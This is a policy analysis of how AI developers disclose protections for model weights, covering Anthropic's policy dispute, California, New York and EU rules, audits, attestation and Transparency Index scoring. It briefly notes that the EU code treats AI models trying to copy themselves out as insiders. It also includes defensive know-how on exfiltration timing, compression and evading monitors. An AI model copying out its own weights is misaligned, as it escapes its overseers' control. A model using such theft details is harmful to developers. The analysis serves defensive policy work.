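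The critic didn't expect such a theft, and estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worthwhile within a year. But the policy had promised protection against a type of attacker, regardless of how likely that attacker was to try.

Anthropic's staff gave two different answers. Its deputy head of information security said the company also applied ASL-3 protections in its partners' data centres and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss particular partners. This fits the ASL-3 report, in which Anthropic said partners must have equivalent controls, such as insider threat protection, audit logs and approval for access.

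Another member of staff said the policy didn't cover the attack. Since 14 May 2025 the policy had excluded "sophisticated insiders", whom it defined as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. He considered anyone with authorised access an insider, including people at a partner company.

The critic replied that most readers would take "insider" to mean an employee of Anthropic. If it also covered everyone at a cloud company who could reach the machines, the exception might apply to two or three thousand people rather than the 50 to 100 readers would expect. The member of staff said he had been thinking of people authorised to access the weights themselves, and didn't know why the policy referred to systems. He believed Anthropic was well protected against partners' employees who could reach the machines but weren't authorised to access the weights,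 though he did not know all the details.

The remaining factual question was whether someone with physical access to a machine could read the weights on it. A defender of the cloud companies pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that none of its own staff can read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in the design. The critic answered that attackers with physical access have often defeated such protections, and that Anthropic itself had published a list of measures data centres would need, most of which were not yet standard. TEE.fail supports the critic somewhat, as does AMD and Intel's refusal to defend against physical attacks of that kind, but neither shows that anyone could take Claude's weights from Amazon's servers.

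The dispute was possible only because Anthropic had listed the attackers it would stop. Anyone could compare that list with the cloud companies' public lists of where they offer Claude. If Anthropic had promised only "industry-leading security", nobody could have accused it of a breach. But the published text could not settle the dispute, because the evidence was in private arrangements with partners. An auditor who had seen those arrangements could have reported whether they covered a partner's own staff, without describing any of the controls.

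The staff member concluded that putting so much specific detail in the policy was probably not a good idea. This is understandable, because Anthropic faced an accusation that competitors with less specific policies avoided. It is also a bad sign for disclosure, because companies that expect to be criticized for precise promises will tend to make vague ones.

### Changes to Anthropic's promises

Anthropic had narrowed its security promise before the dispute began. Until 14 May 2025, its policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic first released a model under ASL-3 that same month.

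In the policy's change log, Anthropic reasoned that the danger ASL-3 addresses arises when large numbers of people can use an unguarded model to make weapons, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft by one of a few employees. That is a reasonable view of how often each might happen. But even if few employees could steal the weights, one thief can put them online for everyone, as happened to a Meta model in 2023.

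Anthropic was also late with one disclosure it had promised. The first version of the policy, in 2023, said that Anthropic would publish a more comprehensive list of its ASL-3 security measures once RAND had released its study of weight security. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical commentary on the second version, points out that RAND published the study in May 2024 but Anthropic never published the list. Anthropic did publish its 17 planned controls in October 2024 and the ASL-3 report in May 2025.

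In February 2026 Anthropic completely rewrote the policy. It had found lists of required controls "overly rigid", and now promises to keep its protections at least as strong as they are and to report noteworthy changes. Readers can no longer compare its practice with a fixed standard for future models, but they get a new description of that practice at least twice a year. The rewrite didn't settle the dispute over partners. In its risk report that month, Anthropic still claimed to protect weights against corporate espionage and still excluded sophisticated insiders, defined as before. It did not say in the section on weight security whether a cloud company's staff are insiders.

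The new policy also separates what Anthropic will do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and RAND's SL4 appears only in the industry recommendations. Anthropic says developers will probably need roughly that level once AI can substitute for the rare experts who could design new biological weapons, or can automate the work of top research teams. It says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own because less careful competitors might then overtake it.

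Outsiders can see from Anthropic's published dates how tight the timing could be. In its roadmap, as of October 2026, Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have met most of its current goals by then. But its main security goal, to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements, is due by 1 July 2027, and the company declines to promise any specific level of protection against future attackers. If the Financial Times is right that Anthropic stood at or just below SL3 in December 2026, it could have a model that needs SL4 security well before Anthropic reaches that level.

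## Deciding who receives which details

A developer can tell different people different amounts about the same security control. It can publish that the control exists, give a regulator the figures, let an auditor inspect the equipment, warn other developers about attacks on it, and keep the remaining details for the staff who run it. Each extra recipient may spot a mistake, but a thief can steal the description from any of them.

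### What each recipient can check, and could leak

Anyone can compare a published statement with the developer's earlier promises and with competitors' statements, as the critic of Anthropic's cloud arrangements did. Publication also reaches experts the developer wouldn't have thought to ask. But readers can't see whether the control described in the statement works, or even exists. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem at social media companies, which publish regular reports but rarely give outsiders enough access to check them. Attackers can also read any published detail, and the developer can't take it back.

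A regulator can demand records and penalise false statements, if the law gives it those powers. It can compare developers with each other, and it doesn't lose a client by being strict. However, it must compete with the developers for specialists, and it may hold several companies' security plans in one place. In 2024 the US agency CISA disclosed that hackers had entered a system containing the site security plans of chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had copied anything, but warned the plants that it was possible.

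Unlike either of these, an auditor can walk through the data centre, read the logs and try to get past the control. It can then tell everyone else whether the developer's claim is true, without revealing the details. But the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. The auditor's staff also become targets, particularly if they work for several developers.

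Other developers need a description of the attacker's method, because they can recognise an attack they have seen themselves and can act on a warning the same day. They should not receive a network plan or a list of key staff, because they are competitors and have no power to make anyone improve.

If a developer keeps information entirely to itself, outsiders can't leak it, but they also can't point out the developer's mistakes. This secrecy is reasonable for a password but much riskier for the design of a whole security system, as RAND's warning about plans that only insiders see suggests.

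The risk of theft depends on how many recipients have a document as well as how well each one protects it. Suppose, for illustration, that each outside recipient has a 2% chance a year of losing a document to a thief. With ten recipients whose risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses it in a year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. A developer can reduce this risk by letting people read the document on its premises instead of sending copies.

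### California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. One of the ten topics it must cover is how they approach "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights".

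The act's text, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), doesn't specify how much detail is enough or define "unreleased". The word presumably covers weights that a company keeps private while selling access to the model, but a company might argue that it covers only models not yet on sale.

Developers may remove passages from the published framework when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years.

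The act doesn't require developers to send the unredacted framework to anyone. California's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models, which only staff with a specific need may read, but it doesn't automatically receive the redacted passages. So the state can't easily tell whether a redaction was necessary, although the Attorney General could presumably demand the full text in a lawsuit.

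Two other provisions partly make up for this. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This makes published security claims somewhat more credible, because a false one can cost the company up to $1 million. The act also protects certain employees who report violations to the Attorney General, including those who have read the full text and know that a redaction hides a broken promise.

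### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law. The two laws have the same computing and revenue thresholds, allow redaction on the same grounds, and require developers to keep the unredacted text for five years.

A developer's framework must describe how it "approaches" its security practices under California's law and how it "handles" them under New York's. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, thought this might make no practical difference, though "handles" may suggest that New York is more interested in practice than plans. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the two laws use the same language here. But the amended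 bill on the New York State Senate's website requires a developer to describe its practices "in detail", and California's act doesn't, so New York's regulator could reasonably expect more than a list of general measures. A developer could still redact the extra detail if it could show that secrecy was necessary.

New York's regulator may be more demanding than California's. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the act, and the act specifically lets it consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. The act doesn't say whether these would be the full or redacted versions. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade, and California's agency has no comparable power to make rules.

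An earlier version of the bill, New York State Senate Bill 6953-A, would have let state officials see a developer's whole safety and security protocol on request, with redactions only where federal law required them. The final act kept the earlier version's provision for a redacted public copy but dropped the state's right to see the full protocol.

California's officials must "strongly consider" the risk to a developer's cybersecurity before passing an incident report to another agency, while New York's office may consider it but doesn't have to. Both states exempt the reports from public-records requests, and New York's exemption still applies after the office shares a report. The exemptions keep journalists from getting the reports through such requests but don't protect them from hackers, who have another place to attack each time a report is shared with another agency.

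DWT warned in April 2026 that both laws were likely targets of a presidential order that tells federal agencies to contest burdensome state AI laws. Compulsory disclosure can also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech, as Bommasani and colleagues point out. The US Supreme Court has required the government to show that a disclosure rule "is appropriately tailored to a sufficiently important goal". A rule that demanded technical details with no exception for security would probably be harder to defend than the present laws.

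### The European Union

Developers that follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI send far more detail to the regulator. The code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that EU regulators will presume that a company following it complies with the AI Act. The code's Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. The Act has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. For models already on the market, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

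A company that signs the chapter must name the attackers its security should stop. The list must include outside groups with almost exactly the same size, time and budget as the criminals in RAND's SL3. It must also cover insiders, which under the code include AI models that try to copy themselves out.

By the time a model goes on the market, the company must give the Commission's AI Office a report describing every security measure and how the measures stop the named attackers. The code suggests RAND's 2024 study as one standard for comparison. If the company has replaced a measure on the code's list, it must explain why the replacement works equally well. It may redact the report only where national security law requires it. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report at least every six months.

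The public gets much less. Companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out anything that would weaken their defences or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Office can compare the summary with the full report to judge whether the company left out too much, but officials in California would first have to obtain the full text.

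One gap in the code is that it exempts a model from the security commitments if it is weaker than some model that anyone can already download. The exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief could download the better model, but it relies on the company to judge correctly which model is weaker. Signing the code also doesn't seem to make companies disclose much more publicly. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored only slightly higher than other companies on the 2025 Transparency Index, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies.

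| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE as amended | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Position in December 2026** | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, under a law the Commission now enforces |
| **What the public sees** | Framework, with redactions | "In detail" framework, with redactions | Summaries, where necessary |
| **Who holds the full text** | The developer, for five years | The developer, for five years | The developer and the AI Office |
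| **Outside audit of weight security** | Not required | Not required | Regular reviews if in-house expertise is inadequate |

### What the US securities regulator cut

Well before these laws, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had to decide how much security detail to demand from listed companies. In March 2022 it proposed requiring them to describe their cybersecurity policies and procedures in annual reports. The descriptions would have covered how a company prevents and detects attacks, how it plans to recover from one, and whether past incidents had led it to change its defences.

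Companies and their advisers objected that security reports would show attackers how to plan an attack. An attacker could also compare reports from many companies and choose the company with the weakest defences.

The SEC accepted much of the objection. Its final rule, adopted in July 2023, drops prevention and detection, recovery plans and changes after past incidents from the list of topics for companies to disclose. The SEC also replaced "policies and procedures" with "processes" to keep operational details out of the reports. Companies must still describe how they assess and manage serious risks from cyberattacks, including whether they use outside assessors and check the risks from their suppliers. They must also explain how the board and managers oversee those risks. A company reporting an incident may omit technical details that would hinder its response.

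An investor can therefore learn that a company hires assessors, but not what the assessors found. That helps the investor judge whether anyone is in charge of security. It is much less useful to a customer who wants to know whether a developer could stop a criminal gang from getting its weights.

The SEC precedent supports leaving operational details out of public documents, but it is weaker support for hiding them from everyone. The SEC was choosing what investors should read. When it cut the details from the public report, it didn't ask companies to file them confidentially instead, though the EU code shows that a regulator can ask for this. The SEC also lacked good evidence of how much the details would have helped attackers, because the studies of securities disclosures don't measure this.

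### Secrecy about the US testing framework

The rules for one important recipient, the US federal government, are secret. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. In November 2026, The Information reported that the Trump administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

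Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) criticises the arrangement and concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. The order says it creates no licensing requirement, but that same month the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

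There are good reasons to keep some of this confidential. A foreign intelligence service would want to know which dangerous abilities government testers found in an unreleased model, or how those testers got access to it. But the government could publish its questions without publishing any developer's answers. The EU does this in its code, which publicly lists what companies must tell the AI Office about their security.

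Without even that much information, customers can't tell whether federal testers check how weights are protected or only what the models can do. They also can't tell how the government protects whatever it receives. Customers therefore learn very little about a developer's security from its statement that it has "worked with the government."

### Certificates and penetration tests

A developer can give the public some assurance about a control by letting someone trustworthy check it in private. An attestation is evidence about a control that comes from an auditor or from hardware and doesn't reveal how the control works. Attestations vary widely in what they prove.

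An accountancy firm writes a SOC 2 report after testing a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report is more valuable because it covers whether the controls worked over a period, often between three months and a year. The audited company normally shows the report only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, and they can see which controls the auditor tested and which failed.

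The company chooses which systems the report covers and describes the controls itself. The auditor usually checks only a sample. If a developer requires two people to approve each access to its weights, but staff skip the second approval 2% of the time, an auditor who checks 25 random cases has about a 60% chance (0.98²⁵) of finding nothing wrong. Checking 150 cases would cut that to about 5%. Customers therefore need the sample size to interpret the result.

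ISO 27001, one of the certifications Anthropic holds, covers how an organisation manages security. The certifier checks that the company identifies its risks, decides how to treat them, assigns people to do so and reviews the results. A certificate usually lasts three years, with yearly checks in between. It shows that the company has an organised way of finding and fixing problems, but it might cover the company's offices and not the machines that hold its model weights. Customers can check this in the scope on the certificate.

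A penetration test is closer to what a thief would do, because the company hires people to break in. If the testers reach the weights, they have proved that a route exists, but how much a failure shows depends heavily on how hard they tried. RAND's SL3 attacker has ten professionals for several months, or roughly 170 person-weeks if they work for four months. Three testers working for two weeks put in six person-weeks, so their failure is weak evidence that the attacker would fail too, particularly if the company told them not to deceive its staff or enter its buildings.

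A developer could publish how long a security test lasted, how many testers took part, what access they started with and which methods they were not allowed to use. None of this would help a thief much. Any route in that the testers found should stay private at least until the developer has closed it.

### Audits for frontier developers

An audit designed for AI developers could test a security control against a specified attacker, which SOC 2 and ISO 27001 don't do. Lawmakers in both states considered requiring audits. According to a California State Assembly analysis, one version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted transparency rules don't require these audits.

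New York's earlier bill set out the process more fully. An independent auditor would have seen unredacted material each year and reported any failure to comply, and the lead auditor would have signed the report. The developer would have published a redacted copy, and state officials could have asked for the full version. The bill would also have required developers to write their protocols precisely enough for an outsider to tell whether they had followed them. An auditor would struggle to check compliance with a promise of "appropriate security".

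The final RAISE Act has no audit requirement, as MultiState notes in *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Large developers in both states must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but this duty doesn't require them to hire anyone to inspect how they protect their model weights.

The EU code includes regular outside security reviews only where a company's own expertise is inadequate. A large developer could argue that its own staff are good enough, but part of the purpose of an outside review is to avoid relying on staff who, however capable, may be reluctant to report that their employer has broken a promise. After a review, the company must give any available report to the AI Office, as far as its confidentiality agreements allow.

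Even in a compulsory audit, an auditor who checks whether a developer follows its own protocol may not object that the protocol is weak. The yearly report can also go out of date quickly, for example if the developer moves its weights to a new supplier's data centre the following week. Audits would be better if auditors named the attacker they considered, covered the suppliers' sites, and had to visit again after a major change.

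### Attestation by hardware

Hardware can check a system far more often than an auditor can. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Before sending a request, the device gets a signed fingerprint of the server's software from the server's hardware. It sends the data only if the fingerprint matches an entry in a public log that Apple can add to but can't secretly rewrite. Apple publishes the logged software so researchers can look for flaws or hidden ways to read users' data.

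This can prove to the user that the server started with the same software that researchers could inspect. It doesn't prove that the software is free of flaws, because researchers may have missed one. As with attested training, the user also has to trust the chip's maker, and physical attacks might still work.

Apple designed the system to protect users' data, including from Apple's own staff. A developer that wanted to prove something about its weights would need a different arrangement. It might not want to publish the software, since attackers could study it too. Instead, an auditor could inspect the software in private and give its fingerprint to a regulator. The regulator's computer could then request a signed fingerprint from each server every day and raise an alarm if any differed from the auditor's.

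The regulator would know that the listed servers were running software the auditor had approved, but not whether another copy of the weights sat on an unlisted server. To find out, it would need a register of every place where the company stores its unreleased weights, like the one the EU code calls for, and an auditor to check that the register is complete. The fingerprint must also cover the settings, because otherwise the approved software could be running with its limits switched off.

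### One control at four levels of detail

A cap on outgoing data shows how a developer might divide information between recipients. The EU code lists limits on output among its protections for weights, and Anthropic has disclosed that it uses a cap. In an invented example, a developer's weights take up two terabytes, and hardware lets no more than 500 kilobytes a second leave the systems that store them. Two of the developer's 40 computing clusters don't have the limit yet.

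| Level | What the description says | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hardware limits outgoing data. Where the limit applies, copying a usable set of weights would take more than ten days. It does not apply everywhere yet. | The public |
| 2 | The rate, the size of the weights, the number of clusters without the limit, the date for finishing the work, and how quickly staff noticed test intrusions | The regulator |
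| 3 | The device's model and software version, the network plan, the two clusters' locations, the rules for exceptions, and the logs | The auditor, on the developer's premises |
| 4 | The amount of data that sets off an alarm, the passwords for changing the limit, and the names of the people who hold them | Only the staff who need them |

The first level gives customers a claim they can compare with other developers' claims. At 500 kilobytes a second, a thief would need 46 days to copy all two terabytes of weights. But he could first shrink them to about a quarter of their size by storing each number less precisely, then copy them in under 12 days. The developer therefore bases its public claim on the smaller copy. It also says that the limit doesn't cover every system, because customers would otherwise assume it did, and because a misleading statement about this could be illegal in California.

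The claim gives the time but not the rate. Anyone who knew both could multiply them to estimate the size of the weights, which many developers treat as a trade secret. A developer with a much weaker cap should publish only that it has a cap and is lowering it, and give the regulator the number. If the limit were 20 megabytes a second, for example, a thief could take the smaller copy in about seven hours, and publishing that figure would mostly encourage him.

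The regulator needs the second level to judge whether the cap is good enough. Ten days is plenty if staff usually notice an intruder within two days, but far too little if they take a month. The regulator can also compare the figures with other developers' and ask why two clusters are still unprotected, without needing to know where they are. The EU code would probably require most of this information, since a company must explain how its measures stop the attackers it has named, while California would accept much less.

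The auditor needs the third level because a description can be accurate while the equipment fails. It should check that every outgoing connection passes through a limiting device and try to send data out without going through one. Knowing the device's model and software version lets the auditor look for known flaws but would also help a thief, so the auditor should read these details on the developer's premises and leave without copies. It can then publish a short statement that the first-level claim was accurate on a given date, and report any inaccuracies to the regulator.

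Nobody outside the company needs the fourth level. The auditor does need to know that the alarm works, which it can test by sending out an amount of data it chooses. Two or three trials are enough, and the auditor shouldn't run many more, because each can halve the range in which the alarm's threshold might lie. Ten trials could narrow a range of 1,000 gigabytes to about one.

Other developers don't routinely need any of the four levels. But if one developer's staff catch an intruder who has cut the weights into small pieces and disguised them as ordinary backups, other developers should hear about the disguise quickly, because the same intruder may already be inside their systems. They can look for it without knowing the first developer's rate, equipment or network plan.

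The developer should revise who receives which details as the control changes. Once the limit covers the last two clusters and the auditor has confirmed it, the developer can publish that fact, because a thief gains very little from learning that a gap has closed.

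## Writing and scoring a security indicator

People who compile indices use indicators to compare what developers disclose about their security controls. An indicator is one narrowly defined question about a developer, with a written rule for which answers earn the point. The wording matters because a company that wants the point will tend to write only what the rule requires.

### The Transparency Index's question about theft

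In 2025, Wan and colleagues added an indicator about model theft to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, citing RAND's 2024 study and guidance from NIST. Like the other 99 indicators, number 56 has a name, a question, notes for the scorer and a sample answer. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* includes all four beside OpenAI's answer.

The indicator "Model theft prevention measures" covers whether a developer discloses how it stops people from copying or publishing the model weights without permission. Its notes list measures that count, such as encrypting stored weights, managing the keys, and checking for suspicious queries. A developer earns the point if it discloses "specific steps taken to safeguard the model weights or that none are implemented".

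Under the last part of that rule, a company that admitted to having no protection at all would get the same point as one with a hundred controls, because the Index measures how much companies tell the public, not how secure they are. This means the scorers don't have to judge any company's security. Several other questions in the Index have a similar rule. For example, a developer can earn points for reporting that it does nothing to reduce its model's risks.

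A point for disclosure does harm when readers mistake it for a rating of security. A customer who sees only a 1 can't tell whether the company has excellent protection or has disclosed that it has none. Anyone who republishes the scores should therefore print the company's answer next to the number.

In the sample answer, an imaginary developer keeps its weights on encrypted volumes and manages the keys in hardware. It monitors queries for suspicious patterns, such as repeated attempts to reconstruct the weights token by token, and it audits all staff access logs monthly.

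### What the sample answer gives away

Wan and colleagues acknowledge the common worry that describing security weakens it, but they believe developers can satisfy this indicator with "minimal, if any, loss to security". As evidence, they note that Anthropic and Google both earned the point, although both refuse to answer some other questions on security grounds. This suggests the two companies think general answers are safe, but it doesn't show how much a particular answer would help an attacker.

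Encrypting stored weights protects them from someone who steals a disk. It does little against a thief who gets into a running system, because the system has to decrypt the weights before the model can work, as OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) points out. Disclosing the encryption gives an attacker almost no help, since any competent thief already expects it, and a customer learns only that the developer hasn't neglected the basics.

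Managing keys in hardware usually means storing them in a special device that never releases them. A thief who reads the sample learns that he can't copy a key file and should look for a machine that already has permission to decrypt the weights, but he would probably have worked that out quickly anyway. The name of the device would help him more, and the sample doesn't include it.

The statement that the developer monitors queries may deter some people. Including an example of a suspicious pattern is less wise. Carlini's team showed that such attacks can work. A thief who knows that the developer looks for repeated attempts can spread his requests over many accounts. Customers gain nothing from the example, so a developer should leave it out.

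The word "monthly" reveals the most to an attacker. A dishonest employee who starts the day after an audit has about a month before anyone reads the log. At one megabyte a second, he can copy a terabyte in less than twelve days, so the audit won't catch him before he finishes, though other alarms might. If the developer instead held audits on random days, averaging one a month, an audit would fall within a twelve-day theft about a third of the time, and the thief couldn't plan around it.

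Customers also learn more from the word "monthly" than from anything else in the sample, because it shows that the check is slow. The developer could give the interval to a regulator and tell the public only that it audits the logs at unpredictable times.

Wan and colleagues' rule requires the right level of detail, since a developer can earn the point without writing "monthly". However, their sample answer gives slightly more detail than is safe. This matters because companies copy the samples. In 2025, the first year the researchers supplied them, almost every IBM answer followed the sample's format.

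The sample also leaves out most of what a customer would want to know, including which attackers the measures are meant to stop, how long they have been in operation, whether they cover every copy of the weights, and whether anyone has tried to get past them.

### Two answers that each earned the point

Eight of the 13 companies earned the point, including Anthropic and OpenAI, whose answers rest on very different evidence.

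The Index's researchers compiled Anthropic's answer from the company's ASL-3 report. The compiled answer, in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, names the four controls that Anthropic described at length but otherwise mostly lists section headings, so a reader has to open the ASL-3 report to learn much. Anthropic still clearly earned the point, because in the ASL-3 report it described controls it was already using and admitted some gaps.

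OpenAI's answer is one sentence that refers readers to its blog post *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*. The scorer gave the answer a 1 because the post "describes mitigations for model theft". The post does describe mitigations, but the rule requires steps that the developer has taken.

OpenAI published the post in May 2024 to call for "an evolution in infrastructure security". It listed six measures under a heading that called them "key investments for future capabilities", and wrote that achieving them would take research and investment:

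- **Encryption on AI chips.** Weights would stay encrypted until they reached the chip. OpenAI called the technology "still nascent" and its success "far from given".
- **Isolation.** The most sensitive systems would work without an internet connection, and a cloud provider's unauthorised staff would be unable to reach the weights. OpenAI wrote mostly about what such systems must achieve, not what its own systems did.
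- **Data centre security.** OpenAI expected strict guarding and wanted to explore remote switches that could cut off a data centre or wipe its data.
- **Audits designed for AI.** OpenAI expected new standards to join existing ones such as SOC 2.
- **AI for defence.** OpenAI reported that it already used its models to analyse security records that human analysts couldn't get through.
- **Backup controls and research.** OpenAI wanted overlapping controls, and research into how attackers might get round them.

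The only step OpenAI had clearly taken was using AI to analyse security records, and this wasn't specific to weights. The post mentions outside audits and ordinary security controls only in very general terms. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI* also presented the six measures as proposals.

OpenAI treated them as future measures too. A month later it published a second post, *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), which referred to the first in a section about developing "future controls". That second post, from June, describes the security OpenAI had at the time. Staff needed approval from more than one person to access stored weights, and the permission expired. Research systems could send data only to approved internet addresses. An outside security company had tested OpenAI's security by trying to break in.

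OpenAI withheld how it detects intruders, which fits Swire's advice to keep surveillance details secret. It was less cautious in naming the software it used to check identities and run research jobs, because attackers can practise attacks on their own copies.

The June post would probably have earned the point, though it covers research systems and not the ones that serve customers. OpenAI also wrote only that its protections for weights "may include" the items it listed. The score of 1 may be fair to OpenAI as a company, but the answer it submitted didn't justify the score. A strict scorer would have given a 0 and asked for a better source.

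Scorers could prevent this mistake by opening every document that an answer cites and copying out the sentence that earns the point. If they can't find a sentence describing a security measure already in use, the answer should score 0.

### Developers that give their weights away

The theft question is one of a group of five, and the published scores for the group show which companies earned the point. Six of the eight developers with closed flagship models earned it, but only two of the five with open-weight flagships, AI21 Labs and IBM, did. The other three, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, scored 0.

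Those three zeros are hard to interpret because a company that lets anyone download its model might have thought the question didn't apply. Under the current rule, it could have earned the point by stating that it doesn't guard the weights because they are publicly available.

The question should still apply to open-weight developers, since they also have unreleased models to protect. They can also change their minds about openness. The Mistral model scored in 2024 was open, but the one scored in 2025 was closed. An attacker who altered a model's weights just before release could also harm everyone who downloaded it.

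An indicator should ask every developer how it protects its private weights from theft. Open-weight developers should also explain how they protect weights from tampering before release and how users can check that their copies are unaltered. If a developer has no private weights, the scorer should mark the theft question "not applicable" and leave it out of the total, so that it doesn't raise or lower the developer's score.

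### How reliable the scores are

Two members of the Index's team each scored all 13 companies on all 100 questions, working independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores, up from about 85% in 2023 and 2024, and settled the other 138 by discussion.

Some of that agreement would happen by chance. The average score before companies responded was about 31 out of 100, and two people who each awarded points at random to 31% of the answers would agree about 57% of the time. The actual scorers' agreement was roughly three-quarters of the way from 57% to 100%, which is good for this kind of work.

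The scorers probably agreed less often on the harder judgements than they did overall, because many answers contain nothing to judge. Anthropic's entry has the same refusal, on commercial grounds, for 27 of the 100 questions, while Google acknowledged not disclosing the information for 30 and Amazon for 33. If 30% of all pairs had such answers and the scorers always agreed on them, they disagreed on about 15% of the rest.

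The researchers then sent each company its scores and gave it a week to respond initially. Companies clarified or corrected an average of 18.9 answers, and their scores rose by an average of 9.71 points, nearly a quarter of the final average. AI21 Labs gained 19 points.

Much of the gain is probably legitimate, because a company knows its own documents better than an outsider. But a company has good reason to contest a 0 and no reason to report a 1 it didn't deserve, so mistakes in its favour, such as the one over OpenAI's blog post, are more likely to go uncorrected. The researchers could correct for this by publishing draft scores and inviting anyone to challenge them.

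Scores also depend on who looks for the evidence. For the six companies that didn't write reports, the researchers searched by hand and with an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4. On average, the agent found information the humans had missed on 13 questions per company and missed information they had found on eight. People checked everything the agent found. Because each search missed information that the other found, a 0 in one of these six reports is weaker evidence that the company disclosed nothing than a 0 in a report the company wrote itself.

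Small differences between companies' scores don't mean much. Wan and colleagues give two different scores for some companies in the same paper, with Anthropic at 46 and 43 and Meta at 31 and 28.

Wan and colleagues disclosed several ties to companies and policies they assessed. Kevin Klyman, who helped lead the work, joined Google in October 2025. They say the scores were final by then and that Rishi Bommasani independently reviewed Klyman's contributions, although their timeline shows the final stage of scoring running from September to December. Bommasani was one of the 13 experts who wrote the EU's code of practice, and the paper compares companies that signed the code with those that didn't. The Stanford centre and institute that house the Index also have partnerships with Google and with IBM, the top scorer.

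The researchers say these partnerships didn't affect the results. Readers can partly check this because the published reports give each company's answer and the reason for its score. An outsider can use these reports to discover that OpenAI received its point based on the wrong blog post.

### Security questions in other indices

The Future of Life Institute left weight protection out of its July 2026 AI Safety Index because companies rarely disclose it. Its researchers looked instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. They were right not to grade what they couldn't see, but leaving weight protection out also gives companies less reason to disclose it. Wan and colleagues found that some companies published new information about weight security because the Transparency Index team asked for it.

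The Institute's existing survey is a good way to ask about weight security. Five of the nine companies answered it in 2026, and many of its questions have a fixed set of options. One question is about the longest time an outside evaluator had continuous access to a model before release, with options from less than one week to more than five weeks. Similar options for a question on weight security would let a company answer without giving an exact figure.

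The Institute's grading method is less suitable because a reader can't trace a grade back to a particular fact about a company's security. Its experts give each company a letter grade for a whole subject, such as risk assessment, and decide for themselves how much each indicator counts. The Institute keeps each expert's grades confidential. The method does let experts allow for things that a points system misses.

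The same problem is harder in nuclear security. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, publishes an index of how well countries protect nuclear material from theft and nuclear plants from sabotage. Its researchers can't inspect individual sites, not least because governments won't allow it. According to NTI's *Economist Impact Methodology* (2023), they score each country's regulations instead.

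The nuclear security rankings use yes-or-no questions wherever possible, so that another team would be likely to reach the same score. For example, a country gets one point if its rules require nuclear facilities to have protection against cyberattacks, and none if they don't. The theft ranking for countries that hold weapons-usable material has 74 such questions, on subjects including guards, insiders, transport and accounting for the material, but none of the answers reveals where a facility's fence is weak.

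When a country's rules are secret, the researchers ask its government about them. If the government doesn't reply, they give the country a 0 or use a substitute measure. For example, if the army guards the material, they may judge the protection by how sophisticated the army's operations are. They consider low scores fair for secretive countries because secrecy reduces other people's confidence in their security. NTI also gives credit for openness that doesn't expose any site, such as publishing annual security reports or inviting international reviewers and publishing a summary of their findings.

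AI indices could borrow several of these ideas. Yes-or-no questions about rules are easy to score and safe to answer. NTI's researchers also rescore earlier editions whenever they change the questions, so readers can compare years. Wan and colleagues introduced 55 new questions in 2025 and left only nine unchanged, which makes the fall in scores harder to interpret.

Other ideas transfer badly. A nuclear operator has to follow its country's regulations, but a developer can rewrite its security policy whenever it likes, so an AI index also needs some evidence of what developers actually do. A substitute measure like the army's sophistication would probably favour large, famous companies whether or not they guarded their weights well. NTI gives no points to a country without cyber rules, while the Transparency Index gives a point to a company that admits it has no protection. Both scoring rules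 make sense, because NTI rates security and the Transparency Index rates openness, but an index that mixed the two rules would mislead readers.

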